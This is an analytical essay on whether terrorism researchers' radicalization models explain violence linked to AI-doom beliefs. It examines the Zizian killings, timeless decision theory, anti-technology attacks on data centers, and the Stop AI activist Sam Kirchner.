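# Radicalization theory applied to AI-doom beliefs, the Zizians and anti-AI activists

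## How terrorism researchers explain radicalization, and how they extended the explanation to AI

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to support or commit violence for a cause. Researchers based their theories of it largely on nationalist, left-wing and jihadist groups. Since 2025, some of them, along with journalists and commentators, have asked whether the theories also fit people who fear artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025, killings in California and Vermont drew attention to an informal group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, whom outsiders call the Zizians. Police and reporters have linked the group to six violent deaths. In November 2025, Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, allegedly threatened staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,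 and prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan. People debating these events have made three claims: that a theory of rational decision-making led the Zizians to violence, that warnings of human extinction push activists towards violence, and that anyone who believes the warnings ought to support it.

AI doom is the belief that advanced AI is likely to kill all or nearly all people. It is common, though far from universal, in the AI safety community, the researchers, writers and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. That community overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong and has discussed AI risk for most of its history. The Zizians came out of the rationalist community and later turned against much of it.

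### The staircase and the pyramids

In 2005 the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed the staircase model, which places terrorism at the top of a narrowing staircase. In the model, people must climb the floors in order, and fewer reach each one. McCauley and Moskalenko summarize the floors in *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017). On the ground floor, people perceive injustice and feel worse off than they should be. On the first they look for options, and on the second they grow angry at whoever they hold responsible. On the third they come to see terrorism as morally justified. On the fourth they join a terrorist group, and on the fifth they learn to regard enemy civilians as less than human and therefore as legitimate targets.

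In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko described terrorists as the tip of a pyramid whose base is everyone who sympathizes with their goals. For the Irish Republican Army, the base was everyone who wanted the British out of Northern Ireland. It is hard to explain why anyone moves up from the base, because people who care about a large cause have a narrow self-interest in letting others take the risks and then sharing in any gains. Small groups help overcome this, because members who know one another can reward those who take part and shame those who do not. McCauley and Moskalenko listed twelve mechanisms that move people up the pyramid.

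| Level | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | A person wants revenge for harm to themselves or to someone close |
| Individual | Political grievance | A person is outraged by an injustice to a group or cause they care about |
| Individual | Slippery slope | Each small radical act makes the next one easier to justify |
| Individual | Love | A person follows a friend, partner or relative who is already radical |
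| Group | Extremity shift | Like-minded people move one another to more extreme positions |
| Group | Cohesion under isolation and threat | Members have no one else to turn to and no other standard to judge by |
| Group | Competition for supporters | Rival groups try to outbid one another |
| Group | Condensation | Conflict with the state drives away the less committed and leaves a hard core |
| Group | Fissioning | Factions compete within the group |
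| Mass | Jujitsu politics | The state overreacts to an attack and so wins the attackers new support |
| Mass | Hate | The public comes to see the enemy as bad by nature |
| Mass | Martyrdom | One person's self-sacrifice moves others |

The slippery slope has some experimental support. In a variation on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, the experimenter left the room and an accomplice posing as a second volunteer suggested raising the electric shock each time the "learner" made a mistake. The shocks were fake, but the real volunteers did not know it. With no authority pressing them, 20 percent raised the shock in 15-volt steps to the maximum of 450. McCauley and Moskalenko's explanation is that anyone who refuses at 315 volts has to admit that something was wrong with giving 300. Milgram measured only what people did, so the experiment cannot show whether their opinions of the learner changed.

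Ten of the twelve mechanisms depend on a person identifying with a group and reacting to a threat against it. McCauley and Moskalenko also describe a set of beliefs that may accompany radicalization: that the group is special, that others have wronged it, that no one will help, and that it is in danger of extinction. The last belief partly resembles AI doom. In the cases they studied, the threatened group was a nation, a faith or a movement with a human enemy. AI doom threatens everyone, including AI developers, so believing in it doesn't divide people into "us" and "them" unless someone also sees the developers as an enemy.

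In their 2017 paper, McCauley and Moskalenko divided the pyramid in two to separate radicalization of opinion from radicalization of action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who are neutral about a cause, through those who sympathize with it and those who justify violence for it, to those who feel a personal moral duty to fight. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to those who attack civilians. A person can skip levels in either pyramid, and can be high in one and low in the other.

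McCauley and Moskalenko concluded that they needed both after looking at data on jihadist terrorism. In polls, at least 5 percent of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who acted was perhaps in the hundreds. From this they estimated that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The estimate is rough and based on one kind of terrorism, so the ratio may be different for AI. Psychologists have found a similar gap between thought and action elsewhere. About 45 percent of college students report suicidal thoughts, and about 5 percent ever attempt suicide.

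### Objections to the models

Researchers have found several problems with models that divide radicalization into fixed stages. Mohammed Hafez and Creighton Mullins reviewed research on Western Muslims who turned to violence and argued in 2015 that the case histories do not show an orderly progression. Marc Sageman found jihadists who joined a militant group through friends or family and took up its ideology afterwards, which reverses the order of two floors in Moghaddam's staircase. McCauley and Moskalenko's main objection is that the staircase treats the step from justifying terrorism to joining a terrorist group like any other, although almost nobody who justifies terrorism goes on to join.

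The psychologist John Horgan questioned the focus on radicalization. He wrote in 2012 that officials who could not predict terrorism began looking for radicalization instead because it was much more common. He added that some people commit political violence without holding radical beliefs. McCauley and Moskalenko agree, and list love, status seeking and the slippery slope among the ways a person who starts with no extreme opinions can become violent.

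Much of the evidence also comes from searching the lives of known terrorists for common features, which cannot show how many peaceful people share them. A 2010 study by Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King is one of the few to include a comparison group. It compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who held radical views but were not violent. Both groups distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy, and many in both had gone through some crisis of identity. The peaceful radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest. The samples are small, so this result is only suggestive, but it counts against treating activism as an early stage of terrorism.

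Radicalisation Research's *Mechanisms of political radicalization* points out that McCauley and Moskalenko's 2008 paper describes a set of pathways but has no underlying theory of why a person takes one and not another. With twelve mechanisms to choose from, an analyst can find one or two that fit almost any attacker after the fact. McCauley and Moskalenko's 2011 book *Friction* added mechanisms such as "unfreezing", the loss of social ties that opens a person to new ideas and comrades. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) again lists twelve, including unfreezing.

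People who act alone, as Moreno-Gama allegedly did, are the hardest to explain. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. The first is isolated, often depressed, and has a grievance. They put Theodore Kaczynski in this group, the "Unabomber" who killed three people between 1978 and 1996 in a mail-bomb campaign against modern technology. The second is socially connected and feels such unusual sympathy for victims that they see acting as a personal duty. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that this second type challenges their model, because radical opinion seems to lead to radical action without a group in between.

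### From anti-technology extremism to AI

Kaczynski is also central to Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines*, the first book-length academic study of anti-technology extremism, meaning support for or use of violence against technology and the people and places that produce it. Lubrano sorts the grievances behind this extremism into three dimensions. The material dimension covers lost work, exploitation and inequality. The ontological dimension covers harm to people's sense of who they are, including alienation and loss of meaning or agency. The existential dimension covers technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilization itself. Lubrano traces these grievances through three milieus: insurrectionary anarchists, who attack the state and its tools without waiting for a mass movement; eco-extremists, who attack on behalf of wild nature; and eco-fascists, who combine environmental themes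 with far-right politics.

AI doom belongs most obviously in the existential dimension, but its adherents mostly belong to none of the three milieus. An April 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, extends Lubrano's scheme to cover such people. Most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists or police might use the technology. The author asks instead what AI does to the conditions in which political violence has tended to arise, and groups the resulting grievances into three domains:

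- *Economic order*: lost jobs, wealth concentrated in a few companies, and the power and water that data centers take from the communities around them.
- *State and institutional power*: governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it for surveillance and war. The prospect of a catastrophe that no institution seems able to prevent also falls here.
- *Social and personal fabric*: loneliness, the loss of an occupation that gave a person standing, and direct injury, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

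Two further ideas connect the domains to violence. An accountability gap exists when an AI system contributes to harm and no identifiable person seems responsible. For example, an algorithm denies a benefits claim, and the people who designed it months earlier knew nothing about the claimant. On this account, people who cannot find a culprit may turn on whoever or whatever makes the system visible, such as an executive, a local official or a building. The "tempo problem" is that AI spreads faster than institutions adapt. Labor law, retraining and courts work over years or decades, and in the meantime people with a real complaint conclude that they have no lawful way to pursue it. The author regards this belief as the most consistent precondition for a move from grievance to violence. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported a related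 worry that talk of AI as inevitable can make people feel desperate.

Hundreds of millions of people live with these grievances, and only a handful have allegedly acted on them. The author therefore treats grievance as only the starting point, the ground floor of Moghaddam's staircase. The processes that Moghaddam, McCauley and Moskalenko describe then lead a very small number of people further up. The article is a theoretical framework. The author does not test hypotheses against a representative dataset or try to predict when or how often attacks will happen, and draws the cases mainly from North America, Britain and Western Europe.

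Even as theory, the argument has some weaknesses. The author calls grievance a necessary condition, but if people can reach violence through love or status seeking, as McCauley and Moskalenko hold, then grievance is not necessary for everyone. The author also accepts the standard finding that people mobilize more readily when they can name someone to blame. The accountability gap might therefore produce resignation, since it leaves no culprit, and the author gives no way to tell when people will resign themselves and when they will look for a substitute target.

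The explanation fits fear of extinction least well. The author treats this fear as a separate kind of grievance because the harm is entirely in the future. The people responsible are easy to identify here, since they run well-known companies, and several have themselves warned that the technology could be catastrophic. According to the author, this grievance can produce violence only if a person finds the threat credible and believes that every lawful means of stopping it has failed. AI safety writing may supply the first belief, but the author describes the lone attacker as adding the second without help.

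### Who has carried out the attacks

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026), a short analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, contains a timeline of recent incidents. Several of the cases had not reached a verdict when the analysis was published in May 2026.

| Date | Target | Who claimed it or stands accused | Stated or reported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI data center in Meudon, France | An insurrectionary anarchist cell claimed it | The operator's alleged part in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza |
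| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed it | Fossil fuels and the power demand of AI data centers |
| April 3, 2026 | None; police in Italy arrested a man for allegedly preparing attacks | A 26-year-old resident of Rome | A wish to return to life before industry; admiration for Kaczynski |
| April 6, 2026 | Home of a city councilman in Indianapolis | No one named | A planned data center |
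| April 7, 2026 | Building site of a research center in Pisa, Italy; electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Anarchist cells claimed both | Links between technology, research and war |
| April 10, 2026 | Sam Altman's home | Daniel Moreno-Gama | The danger of AI to human existence |

Only the last row lists extinction by AI as a motive. The anarchists wrote about surveillance, war and the environment, and their networks are older than the current alarm about AI. Vulkangruppe, for example, has been active since 2011. They usually attack infrastructure and seldom cause casualties, though the Berlin attack left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power. Lubrano finds scattered cells and individuals who are increasingly choosing similar targets, but no sign of a single coordinated campaign. The Altman and Indianapolis cases may instead involve people with no tie to any established ideology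 or network.

The table is one expert's selection, so it cannot show a rate or a trend. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, because existing databases classify them under categories like "anarchist" or "right-wing". Lubrano still describes an ongoing escalation. That may be right, but without such a database it is difficult to tell whether attacks have increased or are just getting more attention.

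The Indianapolis shooting is the best case for trying out the *CTC Sentinel* framework because the reported grievance was local and unrelated to extinction. Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council, had supported a proposed data center in his district, where residents were already protesting its effects on the environment and the neighborhood. Less than a week later, at about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 rounds into his home. Gibson said he found a note under the doormat reading "No Data Centers". The complaint belongs to the economic domain because the community would bear the burdens of a facility whose profits would go elsewhere. It also touches the domain of state power, because the project was advancing despite the protests and a resident could have concluded that protesting would not work. The *CTC Sentinel* article singles out local officials like Gibson as the least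 noticed category of target. They are within reach, and people can associate them with a decision otherwise made by distant companies.

This explanation fits the shooting, but ordinary anger at a politician over an unpopular local decision fits about as well and is simpler. Such anger requires neither AI nor an accountability gap, and a new highway or waste incinerator might have had the same result. Gibson had publicly backed the project, so he was not a stand-in for an absent culprit. The upper floors of the staircase can't be checked here either. Neither Lubrano nor the *CTC Sentinel* article names a suspect, so it is unknown whether the shooter had tried lawful protest first, belonged to a group, or had any settled view that violence was justified. The motive itself is inferred from the note and the timing.

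### "Anti-tech violent extremism" in police documents

American police agencies had begun to write about such attacks before April 2026. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" inside the Philadelphia Police Department that shares intelligence with other agencies, circulated a bulletin on data centers, which Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained and published in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The center judged that "domestic violent extremists", a label that ranges from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to do so around Philadelphia. Its examples included an anonymous user who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to the war against thinking machines in the novel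 *Dune*. It listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", which the US Constitution may well protect, as an indicator of risk.

WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished police and federal documents, including a report by the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau that uses the phrase "anti-tech violent extremist activity." The bureau's analysts expected that upheaval from AI over the next five years might set off large protests, some of which might turn into unrest and extremist violence, especially in big cities. WIRED found the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in no public guide to domestic extremism from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security. It is therefore a working label inside some agencies, with no published definition for checking who falls under it. Other offices used existing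 categories. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that analysts in Virginia wrote about anti-government extremists who believe conspiracy theories and might scout technology facilities.

By September 2026 the Justice Department had warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. It did not mention a particular protest. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, interpreted the warning as aimed at opponents of AI because President Trump had just begun a series of posts blaming China for that opposition. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on timing.

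Lubrano and the *CTC Sentinel* article both warn against treating lawful critics as a threat. Lubrano argues that grouping these critics with violent extremists would seem to confirm what anti-technology extremists already tell their audience about surveillance and control. The *CTC Sentinel* article argues from the framework that if violence becomes more likely when people think lawful channels have closed, policing lawful protest helps to close them. McCauley and Moskalenko described the same danger in general terms as jujitsu politics. Their 2017 paper criticized the Department of Homeland Security for defining violent extremists as people who "support or commit" ideological violence. By their calculation, this definition makes the enemy a hundred times larger than the number of people who will ever act.

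The historical support for the warning comes mainly from the movement against nuclear power. In 1977, police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100 at a protest against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville in France, and parts of a peaceful movement then turned to sabotage. Dieter Rucht, who compared anti-nuclear movements across countries, found that governments that opened talks early avoided the worst escalation. Such comparisons leave some doubt about cause, since governments may also crack down hardest on movements that are already turning militant. Neither Lubrano nor the *CTC Sentinel* article identifies an AI critic whom surveillance drove to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko give police a more practical reason to look past opinions. They suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions ever act. Humam al-Balawi,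 who bombed a CIA base in Afghanistan in 2009, had called for jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

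## Did decision theory lead the Zizians to violence?

Ziz LaSota trained as a computer engineer, interned at NASA and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to join the rationalist community and effective altruism, a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Housing there was expensive, so in 2017 she began recruiting people to live with her on boats. She also took part in events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on how to think better. LaSota's strange beliefs and behavior at earlier events led CFAR co-founder Anna Salamon to try to keep her out of a fellowship, but a committee overruled Salamon. Other staff later raised concerns, and CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

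LaSota and several friends turned against CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They accused both of misusing donors' money, discriminating against transgender women and ignoring animals in their plans for safe AI. In 2019 four of them protested in robes and masks at a CFAR retreat in Occidental, California. After a 911 call, police wrongly believed the protesters had guns and arrested all four. The protesters accused CFAR employees of lying to the police. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called the group a cult and named it after LaSota. The people called Zizians do not use the name or consider themselves a group with a clear leader. In March 2026 LaSota's lawyers rejected both "Zizian" and "cult", as Courthouse News reported in *Lawyers for Jack 'Ziz' LaSota seek competency review*.

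Some of the group later moved into trailers and converted trucks on Curtis Lind's lot in Vallejo, California. They knew Lind from the harbor. During the COVID-19 pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent. Lind sued, one of them allegedly drew a knife on him, and he began carrying a pistol. By November 2022 several tenants faced eviction, according to Courthouse News. Lind said that a group of people lured him to the lot that month and attacked him. He lost an eye, and he shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, who had been at the 2019 protest.

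### The deaths and the court cases

Five more people died over the next 26 months. Two of the six dead, Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were themselves associates of the group.

| Date | Who died | Who stands accused | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, in Vallejo | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, for attempting to murder Lind and for causing Borhanian's death | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
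| December 31, 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, in Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko, their daughter | Murder charges filed June 24, 2026; she denies killing them |
| January 17, 2025 | Curtis Lind, in Vallejo | Maximilian Snyder | Charged in January 2025; could face the death penalty |
| January 20, 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

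The charge over Borhanian's death is unusual because Lind fired the shot. Prosecutors argue that Dao and Leatham are responsible under California's felony murder rule because their attack provoked Lind to defend himself.

The Vermont case has made little progress. It still had no trial date in June 2026, when VTDigger (2026) covered the Pennsylvania charges. In July, Youngblut's lawyer said he had been waiting 18 months for the government's evidence, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). The judge held the first hearing in more than a year on September 28 and set another for November 23, Keays reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026).

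The Pennsylvania district attorney, Tanner Rouse, conceded there was no "smoking gun". WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* lists his evidence, including text messages and shell casings from Zajko's yard in Vermont that matched those at the scene. Rouse believes Zajko had accomplices but does not know who they were. Zajko had already denied the killings in a 20-page handwritten statement, covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025).

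Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank. In her federal case there, she has pleaded not guilty to possessing firearms while a fugitive. She will represent herself at trial, as Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). In March 2026, when a judge ordered an evaluation of her competency to stand trial, Fenton wrote that her exact role was unclear and that prosecutors had not charged her in any of the deaths. The murder charges that followed in June named only Zajko, but Newsday reports that LaSota is accused of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths.

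### Timeless decision theory and blackmail

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. In this theory, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The usual alternative is causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what the act itself will cause.

Blackmail shows how causal and timeless decision theory differ. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10 to keep a secret whose publication would cost the victim $100. Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay, because the demand has already arrived and $10 is less than $100. But a blackmailer who can foresee that answer has good reason to make the demand. Under timeless decision theory, the victim's choice also settles what the blackmailer foresaw, so the victim should compare a policy of always paying with one of always refusing,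 considering how many threats each attracts.

Let h be the harm threatened and c the price demanded. Let q_r be the chance of receiving a threat as a known refuser, and q_p the chance as a known payer. If blackmailers always carry out their threats against people who refuse, then refusing is the better policy when

q_r × h < q_p × c

If h = 100, c = 10 and q_p = 0.9, a victim who pays when threatened loses 9 on average. If blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone and q_r is 0.05, a victim who refuses loses only 5 on average. If blackmailers ignore the victim's policy, q_r is also 0.9 and the refuser loses 90. The two policies break even at q_r = 0.09. Because the harm is ten times the price, a reputation for refusing is worth having only if it cuts the chance of a threat more than tenfold.

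This inequality does not imply that one should use violence. Retaliating is a further option with its own risks, such as injury, prison or death. Even in purely selfish terms, it makes sense only if it deters enough future threats to outweigh those risks, and that calculation leaves out the harm to the other person.

### From refusing threats to escalating

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* makes the most direct published case that decision theory led to the killings. Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected to its more troubled groups for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, and concluded that the Zizians attacked their landlord and shot at police because they believed "an obscure version of decision theory" that says to always escalate when threatened. The group had argued for this theory seriously for years before anyone was hurt.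 Snyder, who allegedly killed Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If that is right, nobody was in a position to coerce him, and the ideas must explain more of the violence.

Several steps connect the theory's treatment of blackmail to a fight with a landlord. LaSota and her friends understood the theory as requiring them to resolutely oppose wrongs in general, including the pressure of social norms. On that reading, a demand for rent or an order from a police officer is a threat like any other. They also thought about very large threats, such as Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. A common answer is to refuse all such blackmail as a matter of policy.

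Someone who sees every threat as the same decision may conclude that giving in to a landlord means giving in to the basilisk too. If that raises the loss from giving in from 10 to 1,000, the average loss from giving in is 900. Refusing is then better even when the other side ignores the policy of refusing and the loss from refusing is 90. If the loss from giving in is large enough, refusing is better whatever the odds.

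"Heroic responsibility", a phrase from Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, means that a person remains responsible for how things turn out even after handing the problem to the proper authorities. A tenant who believes this about the fate of the world will not be content to leave a dispute with a landlord to a lawyer. This reconstruction shows how an intelligent person could have come to see escalation as obligatory, but it does not establish that any of the accused reasoned this way at the time.

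Brennan calls any account of the group "inherently speculative", partly because there are no former members to interview. At least one person has since described leaving. One of the four people arrested in 2019 told *Rolling Stone* about breaking off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind. LaSota's remarks in court are not much help either. When asked her age at a hearing, she answered "Timeless", which her lawyer cited as a reason to doubt her competence.

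The reply to this is that the group misapplied the theory. Refusal works against a blackmailer because the blackmailer chooses victims by predicting who will pay. Lind wanted rent from whoever lived on his lot. Courts enforce eviction orders and officers stop cars without first asking how the tenant or driver reasons about threats. In those cases q_r is about equal to q_p, and refusing is the policy that loses 90. Some landlords do give up on tenants who frighten them, but a court that dropped every case in which the tenant threatened violence would soon face many more threats, so the theory implies that courts should not yield.

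Treating all threats as one decision is also a mistake. The theory concerns the output of a procedure, and a procedure can give different outputs for different inputs, so an agent can consistently refuse to give in to the basilisk's threat and still pay rent.

Yudkowsky's own conduct illustrates a peaceful use of the idea. In February 2025, Snyder used a jail telephone to dictate a 1,500-word letter addressed to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky declined to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." This was a policy of refusing to reward threats and violence.

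Even if the Zizians misapplied the theory, it may have played a part, since people often act on bad versions of ideas. But timeless decision theory alone is not enough to explain the violence. Many rationalists have discussed it since 2010, and almost none have been accused of violence, so something else must have made a few people apply it to landlords and police.

### Life inside the group

Academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, lack of sleep and the power of a leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, saying that the beliefs caused the harm in their own groups. But Brennan's article also contains much of the evidence for the social explanation.

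Brennan traces the trouble first to the people the community attracts. Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, the Sequences, seem to offer readers a way to think better, fix their lives and help decide humanity's future, which appeals most to people with serious problems. Many who ended up in the harmful groups were mentally ill, out of work or cut off from their families, as transgender people often are. They had the most to gain from a group that took them in and were the least able to leave it. Two rationalist virtues add to the danger. "Taking ideas seriously" means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency" includes a willingness to break rules.

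Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results. If AI is about to kill everyone, almost any sacrifice can look worthwhile. People who cannot find useful work on AI risk may join whatever group offers them a role, or spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can contribute.

Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they have goals in the outside world that they can visibly fail at. Brennan's best evidence is a comparison between groups. At Leverage Research, an organization that set out to build a complete theory of psychology, the team that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly healthy. Teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds did much worse, and some of their members came to believe in demons. At Benton House, an early shared home for rationalists, Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed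 and believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program and recovered.

This comparison is useful because, unlike most studies of terrorists, it includes people who had the same beliefs and came to no harm. But it is small and informal. Brennan found interviewees through personal connections, including former partners, and one interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are no more dysfunctional than others, only more interesting to read about. The comparison also explains the misery in these groups better than the killings, since Leverage had the isolation, the grand mission and the strange psychology, but nobody there has been linked to a killing.

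The Zizians do fit the pattern in several ways:

- *Isolation.* Friends of Bauckholt and Youngblut said that the two cut off all contact, one in the fall of 2023 and the other in May 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *From NASA intern to national fugitive* (2025) traces Zajko's path into the group to online chatrooms. McCauley and Moskalenko would expect such people to judge right and wrong increasingly by the group's standards.
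- *Lost sleep.* Members tried to put one half of the brain to sleep while the other stayed awake. An anonymous rationalist blamed this practice for an associate's suicide in 2018. LaSota replied on her blog that the person had done it incorrectly. Lack of sleep impairs judgment, but nobody has shown how much any of the accused had slept.
- *The divided brain.* LaSota taught that the two hemispheres can have different genders and different values, and that each may be good or evil. Such a theory makes it easier to regard an opponent as evil by nature, though it gives no reason to attack one opponent rather than another.
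- *Veganism.* The group regards eating meat as a grave wrong. Anyone who sees it as comparable to murder will find most people guilty of something terrible, which could weaken ordinary restraint.

Dependence on LaSota is the hardest of these explanations to assess. A CFAR employee accused her of seeking out vulnerable and isolated recruits. But members deny having a leader, and between August 2022 and January 2023 most people believed she had died in a boating accident, which she had faked. Snyder's case suggests influence at a distance. But he may have had closer ties than Brennan's account implies, because reporters found a marriage license connecting him to Youngblut. McCauley and Moskalenko's list of mechanisms includes following someone one loves.

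### A landlord, two parents and a border agent

The 2022 attack on Lind began as a quarrel over money, and decision theory is not needed to explain why tenants facing eviction were angry. It might explain why they allegedly chose to fight when they could have moved out. For the 2025 killing, prosecutors allege a simpler motive that also leads people with no interest in decision theory to kill witnesses. They say Snyder killed Lind to keep him from testifying against his former tenants (Open Vallejo, 2025).

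A habit of escalating explains the shooting of Maland better than it explains the other deaths. Nobody had targeted him in advance. He stopped the car for an immigration inspection because a government database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, and prosecutors allege that Youngblut then opened fire. Because the visa was valid, complying might have had few consequences. But people who fear arrest for other reasons also shoot at police, and VTDigger notes that it is still unclear what Youngblut was doing in Vermont.

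In both places, a readiness to fight seems to have increased the danger, even if it was meant to deter threats. Lind armed himself with a gun after a tenant allegedly threatened him with a knife, and he used the gun to kill Borhanian. Federal agents had been watching Bauckholt and Youngblut for almost a week because a hotel employee reported that one of them was carrying a gun.

The decision theory explanation fits the Zajko killings worst. A rule about escalating under threat applies only when there is a threat, and no one has publicly identified one. Hours before the killings, Rita Zajko sent her daughter a birthday message expressing regret for the rift between them. A family quarrel is the more natural explanation, but very few of the many adults estranged from their parents kill them. Rouse said the motive was "difficult at this junction to say".

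None of the victims developed AI. The group's one public confrontation with people who work on AI was the 2019 protest, whose targets were trying to prevent a catastrophe. If belief in AI doom contributed to the deaths, it did so indirectly, by changing how important everything else seemed. One of Brennan's interviewees, who knew the Zizians, said that when every act bears on the fate of the world, small things seem enormous, and eventually a gunfight with the police seems no more remarkable than an argument about who washed the dishes.

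## Do warnings of human extinction push activists towards violence?

Unlike the people accused in the Zizian cases, Sam Kirchner and Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly targeted people who develop AI, and both had said publicly that AI would probably destroy humanity. Their cases are therefore the most direct evidence for the claim that warnings of extinction push activists towards violence. Both men had also been in contact with the protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI.

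### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to halt work on the most advanced AI systems. It has local chapters around the world and a separate American organization, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, describes its methods as peaceful demonstrations and meetings with legislators. Elmore says the group vets volunteers and keeps tight control of its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

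Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI until they began pushing for civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on developing AI and models itself on climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Its members barricaded the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

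PauseAI and Stop AI both prohibit violence and even jokes about it. PauseAI also forbids breaking the law, which Stop AI does openly. Breaking the law puts Stop AI one level above PauseAI on McCauley and Moskalenko's action pyramid, but still below violence. Stop AI's founders used language less restrained than its rules. In September 2024 one of them, Reichstadter, wrote that if the world treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head." Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

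### Sam Kirchner

In a podcast interview in October 2024, Kirchner said that Stop AI's members did not care about their criminal records because everyone might soon be dead. He also said that he was willing to die for the cause and wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. These statements are extreme, but he was calling for a criminal trial. By the fall of 2025, Kirchner, Reichstadter and others were facing charges for blocking OpenAI's doors.

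According to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member in the third week of November 2025 because the member would not give him access to the group's money. He also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. The group kept the money from him, expelled him and told the police. It says he accepted responsibility later that day, and members in touch with him on the evening of November 20 did not consider him an immediate threat. The next morning they found his home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop inside, and they alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

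That day, November 21, callers told San Francisco police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." OpenAI locked down its offices and told employees to take off their badges when they left the building. Kirchner also missed a court date that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Police later warned that he might be armed. He had carried out no known attack by April 15, 2026, when Goldman reported that he was still missing.

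City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Kirchner wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, but Stop AI's public statement says only that the victim was afraid he might get one. City Journal also considered it unclear whether the man in the emergency call was Kirchner. Without the weapon and the call, the case consists of an alleged assault in a quarrel over money and some alarming remarks.

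Kirchner had expected extinction for at least a year before anyone accused him of violence, so the belief alone cannot explain why he allegedly changed in November 2025. By then he was facing trial and had fallen out with his colleagues. The blockades may have been a slippery slope, with each arrest making the next step easier. But other members of Stop AI blocked the same doors and went to court with him, and they called the police after he allegedly turned violent.

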